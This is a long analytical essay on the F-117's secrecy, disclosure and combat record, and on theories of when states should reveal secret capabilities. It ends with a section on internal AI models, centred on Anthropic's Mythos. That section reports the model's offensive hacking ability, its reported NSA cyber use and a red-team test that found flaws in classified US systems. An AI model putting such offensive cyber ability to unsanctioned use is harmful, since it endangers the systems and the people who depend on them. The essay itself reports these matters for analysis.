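In both versions the crews misunderstood each other, and the bomb's guidance was not at fault. That hardly excuses the mission, since the Air Force had picked the F-117 for its accuracy, and accurate bombing requires a clear plan. Joint exercises are meant to expose this kind of mistake, though crews who have trained together for years sometimes make it too. The Panamanian soldiers had apparently been warned and were already in position, but The Aviationist cites reports that the explosions caused some of the intended confusion.

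### The Gulf War, 1991

Iraq's modern air defence system was the F-117's real test. The Air Force sent 42 F-117s to Saudi Arabia, and during the 43-day air war they flew about 1,300 missions without loss or damage. They flew about 2 percent of combat sorties, and Dischinat, in *Airframe*, repeats the Air Force's claim that they covered 40 percent of strategic targets. Boyne notes that some people believe the Iraqis never tracked one.

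The claims about accuracy were less well supported. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the wing's own database and published its findings in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). The table compares those findings with what the Defense Department, the wing and the manufacturer had claimed.

| | Claim | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped that hit | 80 percent (Defense Department) | Between 55 and 80 percent |
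| Planned strikes in which the F-117 hit its target | None | Between 41 and 60 percent |
| Targets hit on the first night | 37 (Lockheed) | 57 percent of those 37 |
| Iraq's air defences after the first night | Collapsed (Lockheed) | Weakened but still working; F-117s reportedly hit 9 of their 15 air defence targets |
| Other aircraft sent against central Baghdad | None (37th Fighter Wing) | Some, early in the war |

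One of the two hit rates counts only strikes in which a bomb was dropped, while the other counts all planned strikes. Of 2,271 planned strikes, a quarter ended with no bomb dropped, mostly because of bad weather. If an F-117 drops its bomb on three out of four planned strikes and hits 55 to 80 percent of the time when it does, 41 to 60 percent of planned strikes succeed.

The range for the bombs themselves is wide because the records were poor. The wing had reported 1,677 hits, but GAO found that 535 of them, nearly a third, had no supporting video or conflicted with other information in the database. Some entries credited a hit but also recorded a miss distance, in one case about 540 feet. In peacetime training, the wing had treated a bomb more than 3 feet off as a gross error, but in the war it counted a hit whenever the bomb had probably hurt the enemy, even if it had struck the wrong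 bunker. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to send another aircraft, but the Air Force was also telling the public that its pilots could pick out a particular vent or door.

The lowest figure, 55 percent, excludes every doubtful hit, though GAO thought some of those were probably genuine. GAO called the aircraft highly effective and acknowledged that its accuracy may have been unprecedented. The Defense Department accepted that its 80 percent figure had been exaggerated, but replied that landing two bombs in five on target was still a huge advance. That figure understates the accuracy of the bombs dropped, because it includes strikes on which no bomb fell.

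Others attacked the study as a whole. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on an earlier summary of the study, said it was hard to imagine worse military advice. Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, complained in The Spokesman-Review that GAO had ignored that the advanced weapons faced much tougher defences. That is a fair objection to comparing the F-117 with cheaper aircraft, but it does not affect the count of bombs that hit.

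The absence of F-117 losses is the best evidence of what the Air Force had been holding back, but it too has limits. GAO found that other types of aircraft also attacked targets in greater Baghdad, where the defences were as intense as in the centre, without casualties. The F-117's 1,300 missions without a loss also do not prove that the risk was zero. If the risk had been 1 in 430 per mission, the Air Force would have expected to lose about three aircraft but would still have had about a 5 percent chance of losing none.

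### Was the restraint worth it?

The Air Force developed the F-117 to get past Soviet air defences, but the war in which it would have faced them at full strength never came. The decision to hold the aircraft back could still have been right, depending on how likely such a war was and how valuable surprise would have been in it.

Some invented numbers show when it made sense to keep the F-117 out of the 1986 raid on Libya. Suppose that officials saw a 10 percent chance of leaving an F-117 in Libyan hands, and a 2 percent chance of war with the Soviet Union while the secret still mattered. Using the aircraft would have had a 0.2 percent chance, or one in 500, of spoiling the surprise in that war. Refusing made sense if an unexamined F-117 was worth at least 500 times as much in that war as over Libya, which is not absurd for a war that might have killed millions. The Gulf record suggests that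 10 percent was too high. Even if each aircraft had a 1 in 430 chance of being shot down per mission, the chance of losing any of eight aircraft to enemy fire would have been less than 2 percent. But officials had no such record in 1986, because nobody had yet flown a stealth aircraft against live defences.

The calculation should count only the value of surprise, not the full value of the aircraft, because only surprise was at risk over Libya. The Iraqis had more than two years' notice that the F-117 existed and still could not stop it. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999 and had its wreckage to study, yet the Air Force sent F-117s to Baghdad again in 2003. The Soviet Union would have made much better use of a warning than Iraq or Serbia did, but an F-117 that the enemy knew about was evidently still worth a great deal.

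The weather would also have limited the F-117 in a war with the Soviet Union, which it was built for. Its pilots had to see a target to guide a bomb onto it, and bad weather stopped 18 percent of planned strikes in the Gulf War. According to GAO, clouds lie at or below 3,000 feet 9 percent of the time over Baghdad and 64 percent of the time over St Petersburg.

On balance, refusing to use the F-117 over Libya looks defensible, because the gain would have been modest, other aircraft could do the job, and nobody could yet reliably estimate the risk. The everyday secrecy is harder to defend, because its harm was certain and it made the aircraft less valuable in the war the Air Force was saving it for. In terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, the Air Force protected P, the chance that an unused secret survives, by accepting a smaller gain when it finally used the aircraft.

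That did not matter much in 1990, because the F-117s reached Saudi Arabia in August and did not have to fight until January. The wing had almost five months to prepare alongside the forces it would fight with. If a war had started in Europe in 1986, the pilots might have had only a few days to prepare, and most of the officers planning the air campaign would never have heard of their aircraft.

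## How the F-117 was disclosed, and when revealing pays

The US government could have ended most of these problems at any time by admitting that the F-117 existed. It disclosed the aircraft in stages over about ten years, apparently more because of leaks, budgets and elections than to impress the Soviet Union. Scholars of strategy have since asked when a state gains by revealing a secret capability, using stealth as one of their cases.

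### Announcing the technology, August 1980

Stealth began as an open research programme. In June 1975, within a year of the first studies, *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was paying three companies to design an aircraft that could evade radar (Mahnken 2020, *Selective Disclosure*). The Pentagon made the programme's existence secret in 1977. The following year Benjamin Schemmer, editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article about it from unclassified sources, but withheld it at the Pentagon's request.

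On 22 August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told reporters that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not intercept. In the transcript, Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), Brown said that leaks over the previous few days had made it pointless to deny the programme. William Perry, the under secretary for research, then listed what would stay secret: the techniques, how well each one worked, and the characteristics, budgets and schedules of particular aircraft. When a reporter objected that newspapers had written about an invisible bomber in March 1979, Brown asked why the reporters were all there.

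In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue*, Brown concedes that the Soviets would know one of the aircraft was coming, but too late to intercept it. He acknowledged the technology but said nothing about the F-117, which remained secret. Lockheed was already building it, and it first flew ten months later.

Brown spoke during a presidential election campaign. Ronald Reagan was attacking President Jimmy Carter as soft on defence, partly for cancelling the B-1 bomber in 1977, so news of a better bomber was very welcome to the administration. The Press' *F.B.I. probe of leak* (1980) reported that Reagan and his allies accused the administration of leaking the secret on purpose and giving the Soviets as much as ten years' warning.

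A congressional subcommittee with a Democratic chairman looked into the charge. Its report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), found several facts that were hard to reconcile with an effort to limit damage. On 18 August Perry had offered Schemmer an update on the programme for publication, and seemed anxious to have it in print by the 21st, the day before the press conference. Schemmer told him it was irresponsible to release it. On 20 August Perry stressed the need for absolute secrecy in a briefing to the full committee, and that evening ABC television showed charts and drawings of the aircraft. The Pentagon did not ask for an investigation of the earlier leaks until 26 August, the day before the subcommittee's hearings began.

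Brown defended the disclosure by saying he had only three choices. Saying nothing would have amounted to confirmation and set reporters racing for more details, and denying the story would have been wrong and unworkable. So he admitted what had already leaked and drew what he called a "firebreak" around the technical details. Perry added that he had expected the secret to come out anyway, because the programme's annual funding had grown perhaps a hundredfold and more officials, members of Congress and contractors had to know about it each year. After an earlier Washington Post story on 28 June, he had advised Brown to prepare for a controlled announcement.

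The subcommittee was not persuaded, and concluded that the press conference was meant to make the administration look good in an election year. It could not decide whether the administration had also arranged the earlier leaks. The charge that Carter ordered them rests on testimony from Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, who said unnamed sources in the Pentagon and the White House had told him so. Carter denied it in writing. Perry's explanation of why the secret could not last is convincing, but it does not explain why he wanted another article in print before the press conference. The election probably affected when and how publicly Brown spoke.

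General Richard Ellis, whose Strategic Air Command would have flown any stealth bomber, thought that years of warning would "sound the death knell" of the new technology. The subcommittee agreed that Brown had done serious damage. It argued that official confirmation helps a rival much more than rumour does, because the rival can then decide with confidence where to spend its money. This is a good argument in general, but Soviet behaviour over the next decade gives it only limited support.

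### The F-19 and the crashes

Newspapers were soon writing about a stealth fighter as well as a bomber. *Stealth Technology*, Drew Middleton's May 1983 article in The New York Times, mentioned reports that the Air Force was developing one. The F-117 became operational five months later. *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, a newspaper article from May 1986, said that at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters were hidden from most public accounts and probably cost $40 million to $50 million each. The price was about right, but the number of aircraft was roughly double the true figure.

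Most people called the aircraft the F-19. It appeared under that name in Tom Clancy's novel *Red Storm Rising*, and the Testor's model company sold a 12-inch plastic kit of it. Time reported in 1986 that the makers called the kit 80 percent accurate and that it was selling well among the Lockheed workers who had helped build the real aircraft, but the kit looked very little like the F-117. The press had found out that the aircraft existed, who made it and roughly what it cost, but had its name, numbers and shape wrong, and the shape would have been the most useful of these to a Soviet radar engineer.

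The crashes revealed more. After Major Mulhare's F-117 hit a hillside near Bakersfield in July 1986, the Air Force declared the site a national security area and refused to say what he had been flying or where he had taken off. Reporters could tell from this secrecy that the aircraft was important. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Washington Post soon quoted defence sources who said about fifty stealth aircraft were ready for combat, and within days the Sacramento Bee described the base at Tonopah.

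The accident that did most to expose the unit was the crash of an A-7, its cover aircraft, shortly after the second F-117 was lost in October 1987. Reporters discovered that the A-7's pilot belonged to the 4450th Tactical Group, which they already knew had been Mulhare's unit. Experts noticed that the group apparently had the only A-7s left in the active forces, and worked out that its pilots used them to practise in daylight because they could fly the stealth aircraft only at night. The A-7 had been excellent cover against anyone who saw one aircraft or heard one radio call, but it was unusual enough to identify the unit once people could connect several incidents.

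In August 1986 a congressional panel heard that there had been "a complete breakdown" of security at Lockheed. *Pentagon holds back ‘stealth’ progress cash* (1986), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, mentioned in passing that Lockheed was building a stealth fighter, two years before the US government acknowledged the aircraft.

### One photograph, then a public showing

The Reagan administration acknowledged the F-117 on 10 November 1988, two days after the presidential election. It had accused the Carter administration of using stealth to win votes in 1980, and Mahnken finds that it delayed its own announcement until the voting was over. The official reasons for the disclosure were that the Pentagon no longer thought total secrecy was worth the money and that the pilots needed to fly by day. *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times that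 December, called the aircraft one of the military's "worst-kept secrets" and confirmed that daytime flights had begun.

The Pentagon released a single blurred photograph, taken from an oblique angle, that showed the F-117's flat panels but hid its outline. Five months later, a photographer with a telephoto lens took a grainy picture of an F-117 near Edwards Air Force Base in California. Aviation Week's *Unveiling The Stealth Fighter* describes how the magazine published the picture, which showed the whole silhouette, including the angle of the wings and the W-shaped rear edge. Daylight flying was one of the main benefits of acknowledging the aircraft, but it soon exposed the outline that the Air Force had tried to hide.

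After the F-117's first combat mission, in Panama in December 1989, the Pentagon quickly leaked word of a success. Time's *Bombing Run on Congress* argued that the real audience was the US Congress, since Panama had no effective radar for a stealth aircraft to evade. The Air Force said it had chosen the plane for its accuracy, which is also plausible. But early publicity made the mission sound more impressive than it was. In the Los Angeles Times' *1st Combat for Stealth Fighter* (1989), military sources described aircraft "slipping past air defenses".

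On 21 April 1990 two F-117s flew from Tonopah to Nellis Air Force Base and taxied up to a stand full of spectators. Many of the pilots' families saw the aircraft up close for the first time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990), officials still would not say what weapons it carried or whether its pilots used night-vision goggles. The magazine's reporter worked out a good deal by looking at the aircraft, including where the infrared sensor and bomb-guiding laser probably were. The Air Force did reveal the programme's total cost, $6.56 billion. By that summer the wing had taken part in three large exercises, so that other units could at last learn to plan and fly with it.

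### The aircraft lost over Serbia

In March 1999, on the fourth night of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, Serbian forces northwest of Belgrade shot down an F-117 with a barrage of SA-3 missiles, a Soviet design from the early 1960s. Mahnken attributes the loss to simple but clever Serbian tactics, a good deal of luck, and poor planning by Americans who had become overconfident. The Serbs had no wreckage to study beforehand, but they had adapted to the way the Americans flew, which made the aircraft vulnerable even though its stealth still worked.

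Weinberger had feared a loss like this when he reportedly kept the F-117 out of the Libya raid thirteen years earlier. Serbia put parts of the aircraft on display in a Belgrade museum and reportedly gave others to Russia. Mahnken cites a 2001 Aviation Week report that the Russians had admitted testing the wreck. It is less certain whether this helped their air defences find stealth aircraft, as some accounts say. Photographs already showed the aircraft's shape. The wreckage would have added samples of the coating and details of how Lockheed had built the structure, but by then the design was about twenty years old. The same wreck would probably have been worth much more to the Soviet Union in 1986, when its engineers did not have a reliable picture of the aircraft.

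### What hiding and revealing each give up

Axelrod and Iliev's formula for when to use a secret capability leaves out deterrence, which is where *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, made the same point about secret weapons programmes: "There's no deterrence in a black program."

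Green and Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their military value once a rival takes countermeasures. Such capabilities usually exploit a weakness that the rival could repair if it knew about it. Ultra is an almost perfect example. If the owner hides the capability, the rival overestimates its own chances and may start a war it would otherwise have avoided, but proving that the capability exists lets the rival repair the weakness. Claiming to have it without offering proof would avoid both problems if the rival believed the claim, but the rival has no reason to.

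The better an enemy can counter a secret weapon, the more revealing it must reduce the chance of war to be worthwhile. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of losses in a war, or 80 if it used a secret weapon by surprise. If it revealed the weapon and the enemy partly countered it, the losses would be 90. Revealing it would then be worthwhile only if this made war less likely by more than a ninth. If the enemy could counter the weapon completely, war would have to become less likely by more than a fifth. If the enemy could not counter it, any reduction would be enough. The Allies had nothing to gain by revealing Ultra, because the war it might have deterred had already begun.

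Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, expect states to signal a secret capability in a long peacetime competition when they could duplicate it by other means and doubt that the rival can counter it. Their earlier article describes one case of concealment and one of disclosure. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Nothing else could replace it, and the Soviets could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This revealed that the United States could listen to Soviet air defence, but it had other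 sources, and changing the whole communications system would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

Their main evidence comes from the hunt for submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would respond, for example by making their submarines quieter. Then a spy ring told the Soviets, who did respond, and the Americans needed years to regain even part of their advantage. This case supports the part of the theory about countermeasures particularly well, because the secret came out against American wishes and the Soviets responded as feared.

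Holmes (2020) summarises the later history in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long. Early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast. When longer-range missiles arrived, the submarines could have used the whole ocean, but they stayed in "bastions" near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. Better Western tracking was one reason, so knowledge of an American capability probably changed what the Soviet navy did. But the new missiles also made it possible to stay at home, and Holmes thinks the Soviets had long preferred defence anyway, so it is difficult to say how much any American signal contributed.

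Holmes makes two practical objections. First, a state can often show what a weapon does while hiding how it does it, so it need not choose between complete secrecy and complete openness. Brown's firebreak was an attempt to do this. Second, a hidden weapon may perform badly because nobody can practise with it under realistic conditions, so secrecy has military as well as political drawbacks. The F-117's long absence from joint exercises fits this second objection, as does Mahnken's example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun. France developed it in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army never worked out how to use it, and it made little difference in the war of 1870.

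### When a rival copies the secret

In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog respond to Green and Long's article by raising a different danger, the spread of technology, and Green and Long reply. A rival who cannot counter a capability may still be able to copy it. The House subcommittee had worried about this in 1981, when it compared stealth to the atom bomb, which the Soviets had duplicated.

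In *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984), the CIA was certain that the Soviets had had no stealth programme in the 1970s. It thought they had probably stepped up their research in the early 1980s because the Americans were so obviously interested. It expected them to deploy some existing aircraft and cruise missiles within the decade with a coating that cut their frontal radar cross-section by a factor of ten. Because detection range varies with the fourth root of radar cross-section, a radar would then detect them from the front at about 56 percent of the original range, a useful improvement but far less than the F-117 achieved.

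How much copying matters depends on what each side has to lose. When a reporter asked Brown in 1980 whether the Soviets might catch up, he replied that a Soviet stealth aircraft would weaken American air defences, but that the United States had spent far less on its defences than the Soviets had on theirs. He put Soviet spending at tens of billions of dollars, "probably over $100 billion". The Soviet Union would therefore have lost more if both sides had stealth. An owner should worry much more about copying if it has invested heavily in defending against the capability it is about to reveal. It should worry less if it is about to introduce something better, as the Air Force was when it acknowledged the F-117 twelve days before rolling out the B-2 stealth bomber.

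### Did disclosure make the Soviet Union spend more?

Mahnken argues that disclosure can also provoke a rival into spending money badly. The Soviet Union was an attractive target because it devoted about 15 percent of its military budget to air defence, roughly as much as to its navy. If American bombers could get past its radars and missiles, Soviet leaders would have to rebuild the system or accept that it no longer protected them. Either way, they would have less to spend on forces that threatened the United States.

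Mahnken suggests that an owner ask how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy is likely to react, how quickly and easily it could respond, and how soon the owner could produce something better. The answers for Ultra are the opposite of those for the F-117. Germany could have stopped Bletchley from reading its messages within weeks and with modest effort, and Mahnken lists codebreaking among the secrets that states have always guarded most closely. The Soviet Union would have needed many years and a great deal of money to counter stealth.

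In War on the Rocks, Mahnken says the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 was one of several cases in which the United States used this approach successfully. His best evidence is that the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 percent a year after the F-117 was deployed, to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors.

The dates weaken this argument. The United States deployed the F-117 in 1983 and acknowledged it in 1988, so if the increase began with deployment, the acknowledgement cannot have caused it. Brown's announcement and the press reports might have, but so might the B-1B bomber and the new cruise missiles, which the United States was developing openly. Nobody can say how much of the increase was a response to stealth without knowing how fast the budget had been growing before. The 1988 unveiling also had little time to impose costs, because the Soviet Union ceased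 to exist only three years later.

The Soviets had also learned a lot before the acknowledgement. According to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, the CIA found in an August 1988 memo that one journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. The CIA judged that the Soviets probably understood the American programmes well and had begun one of their own. They therefore probably learned little about the aircraft's importance from one blurred photograph three months later, beyond what they already suspected.

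The Soviets had noticed the economic argument too. In 1986 Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted a complaint in the Soviet armed forces' newspaper that stealth might become part of an American policy of "economic attrition". This shows that Soviet officers understood the idea, though the newspaper existed partly for propaganda and had every reason to accuse the Americans of it. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* suggests that a battle impressed Soviet leaders more than any announcement. It says they were stunned in 1982 when Israel's air force destroyed Soviet-built air defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, displaying the West's technological lead.

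The evidence that the Soviets could not counter stealth is stronger. A US intelligence estimate of August 1985, which Mahnken cites, concluded that stealth aircraft could get through Soviet air defences for at least another decade. The existing sensors and computers were too limited, the system was too large and expensive to replace quickly, and new equipment took about ten years to develop. The Americans knew an unusual amount about these defences because Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, had spied for them from 1977 to 1985. According to Green and Long, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft in 1988, eight years after Brown's announcement.

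By Green and Long's reasoning, the United States had a good case for acknowledging the F-117 by 1985, when it knew the Soviets could not respond for years. It waited until 1988. The delay may have reflected the other half of their rule, since the B-2 was not yet ready and the F-117 was the only stealth aircraft in service. But the known reasons for ending the secrecy were its cost, the restrictions on flying and the election calendar. Domestic politics also loosened the secrecy around the B-2. The Air Force published the bomber's overall cost in 1986 because members of Congress suspected the Pentagon of using classification to avoid scrutiny. The outcome fits Green and Long's theory reasonably well, but there is little sign that officials reasoned that way.

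### Revealing a false version

Green and Long suggest that a weapon's owner can sometimes deter a rival without giving the secret away, by advertising what the weapon does and lying about how it works. They think the United States did this with stealth. French intelligence had obtained documents showing which Western technology the KGB was trying to steal, which led to a deception campaign. One of the CIA officials behind it later claimed that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft. If it did, the effect is hard to see. In a 1988 memo, the CIA credited the Soviets with a good understanding of the stealth programmes, and the slow pace of Soviet development is enough to explain the lack of countermeasures.

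A better-documented attempt at deception shows the risks. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army tested an interceptor designed to destroy a missile warhead by hitting it. Mahnken describes a secret plan to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would believe in a defence that did not yet work. The first three interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to be convincing. For the fourth test, officials stopped using the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. They ended the deception partly because the Soviets would have doubted American technology in general if they had discovered one bluff. Belief in stealth depended on the same reputation, since nobody outside the programme could check Brown's claims in 1980.

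### Revealing in a crisis

Brown's announcement and the 1988 acknowledgement both came in peacetime. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis. It might do so instead of taking military action. It might do so to reduce the danger when both sides are deliberately raising the risk of war to make the other back down. Or it might do so to make up for weakness on the battlefield, since a state that expects to lose with its known forces has less reason to keep a capability secret.

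These results come mainly from a mathematical model of bargaining. The text republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) explains that states hide or exaggerate their strength so often that the historical record is uneven and biased. That is a fair reason to use a model. The same bias affects Green and Long's cases, because successfully hidden capabilities are missing from the record. But a model can only show what follows from its assumptions, and this one depends on the rival believing what it is shown.

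Mahnken expects revelations to work better in peacetime than in a crisis, because a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political aims that brought two states to the edge of war, and because confusion makes any signal easier to misread. The F-117's one comparable test slightly supports this view. Pictures of the aircraft and descriptions of what it was supposed to do were public by the time it arrived in Saudi Arabia in August 1990, but Iraq stayed in Kuwait. At that point the F-117 had fought only in Panama, where it had little chance to show what stealth could do.

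## AI models used internally: the record so far

Outsiders may know a lot or almost nothing about an AI model they cannot use. A developer may use a model for its own work before anyone else has heard of it, or announce it but give access only to chosen organisations. It may also supply the model to a government for secret work, so that people know the model exists but not what the government does with it. Anthropic's Mythos was in each of these positions at some point in the first half of 2026. The main dates are now fairly well known, but important parts of the story rest on unnamed sources.

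### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic began using a first version of Mythos internally on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written about four months later. The date fits a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses the chart to date an early version to late February, by which time most employees had access.

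Anthropic announced Mythos six weeks later, but it had already revealed the secret by accidentally exposing draft documents about a new tier of models called Capybara, larger and more capable than its Opus models. The company said at the announcement that it would restrict Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their software. The public got a limited version, Claude Fable 5, in June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos.

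| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic starts using a first version internally | The essay's date, which fits METR's chart |
| Before 7 April | Anthropic accidentally exposes draft documents | The documents |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview but withholds it from the public | Anthropic |
| April | News reports say the NSA is using it | Unnamed sources |
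| Early June | The Financial Times reports that the NSA is using it for offensive cyber operations | Unnamed sources |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Senator Mark Warner says Mythos broke into classified systems | Warner, citing the head of the NSA |
| Mid-June | The government bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The directive and Anthropic's response |
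| 23 June | A US official corrects Warner's account | Unnamed official |

### Secret work for the NSA

Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays a Financial Times report, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos to specialised tasks and help staff use it. The sources expected the model to be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but they did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, goes further than this evidence, but the article says only that Mythos could be used to break into Chinese or Iranian networks.

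The arrangement was surprising because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. In January the department and Anthropic had been negotiating a $200 million contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused because it objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early March the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which put an American company in the same category as the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, and Anthropic sued. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic was still theoretically banned from serving any part of the department, but The Decoder reports that the ban did not cover the NSA.

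Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. The unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together as part of Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a red-team test, in which the owner of a system arranges an attack on it to find its weak points.

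The official's version is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and a senator summarising a technical briefing could easily confuse finding a flaw with breaking in. But the official had reason to play down weaknesses in the government's systems, and outsiders cannot check either version. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The correction confirms that Anthropic was working with intelligence agencies on secret systems, but the report of offensive use still depends on the Financial Times's sources. If that report is right, the NSA was looking for flaws to exploit while other organisations used the same model to repair them. By early June Anthropic was extending access to 150 organisations in 15 countries. A flaw that the NSA found with Mythos was therefore more likely than usual to be repaired before the agency used it. In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, this means a low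 P (the chance that an unused secret survives), which favours early use.

### The June directive

In early June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. Ten days later the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all its customers, according to the Associated Press, but said the potential security issue the government had raised did not justify such steps. The NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos too, although the order was aimed at foreign nationals.

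More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models for security audits. They argued that taking away the best defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing quickly.

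The two halves of this argument partly conflict. If other models were nearly as good as Mythos, the directive did little to stop attackers, but it also did little harm to defenders who lost access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so this evidence supports the letter's claim that they had alternatives, but the letter may have understated what attackers would gain.

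Governments, like companies, can therefore widen the gap between internal and public models. *Beware delaying public deployment* also mentions that the US government restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The paper notes that the directive against Fable may have delayed Anthropic's internal use of the model, though not its development.

### How far ahead the internal models are

The best public estimate of the gap comes from a single METR chart, which plotted the scores of Anthropic's internal and public models over time and dated each internal version from when most employees could use it. Brinton calculated the difference for every day from late February, when the early version of Mythos appeared, to late September, when a version labelled "Model 4" appeared. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points, or 5.4 if the calculation allows for the period when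 Fable was unavailable.

The points come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI created. The index combines results from many tests into one score, using a statistical method that jointly estimates how hard the tests are and how capable the models are. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic uses the same method but adds results from its internal tests.

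When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On that basis, Anthropic's staff were working with models that could handle tasks about twice as long as the best model available to its customers could.

Epoch AI found that the best public models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Anthropic's 5-point internal lead equals a little over four months of progress. More recent progress seems to have been faster. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points, or four months. That is 2 points a month, which would make Anthropic's lead about two and a half months.

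These conversions are rough. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because the two sets of tests have too few results in common. The gap also varies around the average, shrinking whenever Anthropic releases a model and growing again when a new one comes into internal use. METR's dates start when most employees had access, so the estimate leaves out any earlier period when only a small team was using a model.

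METR drew the chart for a larger study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

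The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3, measured against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Even a factor of two, near the middle of these ranges, would greatly widen the gap. A company that always releases its models about four months late would be 5 points ahead internally at the old rate of 14 points a year, and 10 points ahead at twice that rate.

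METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR's access was also limited, because it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

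*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

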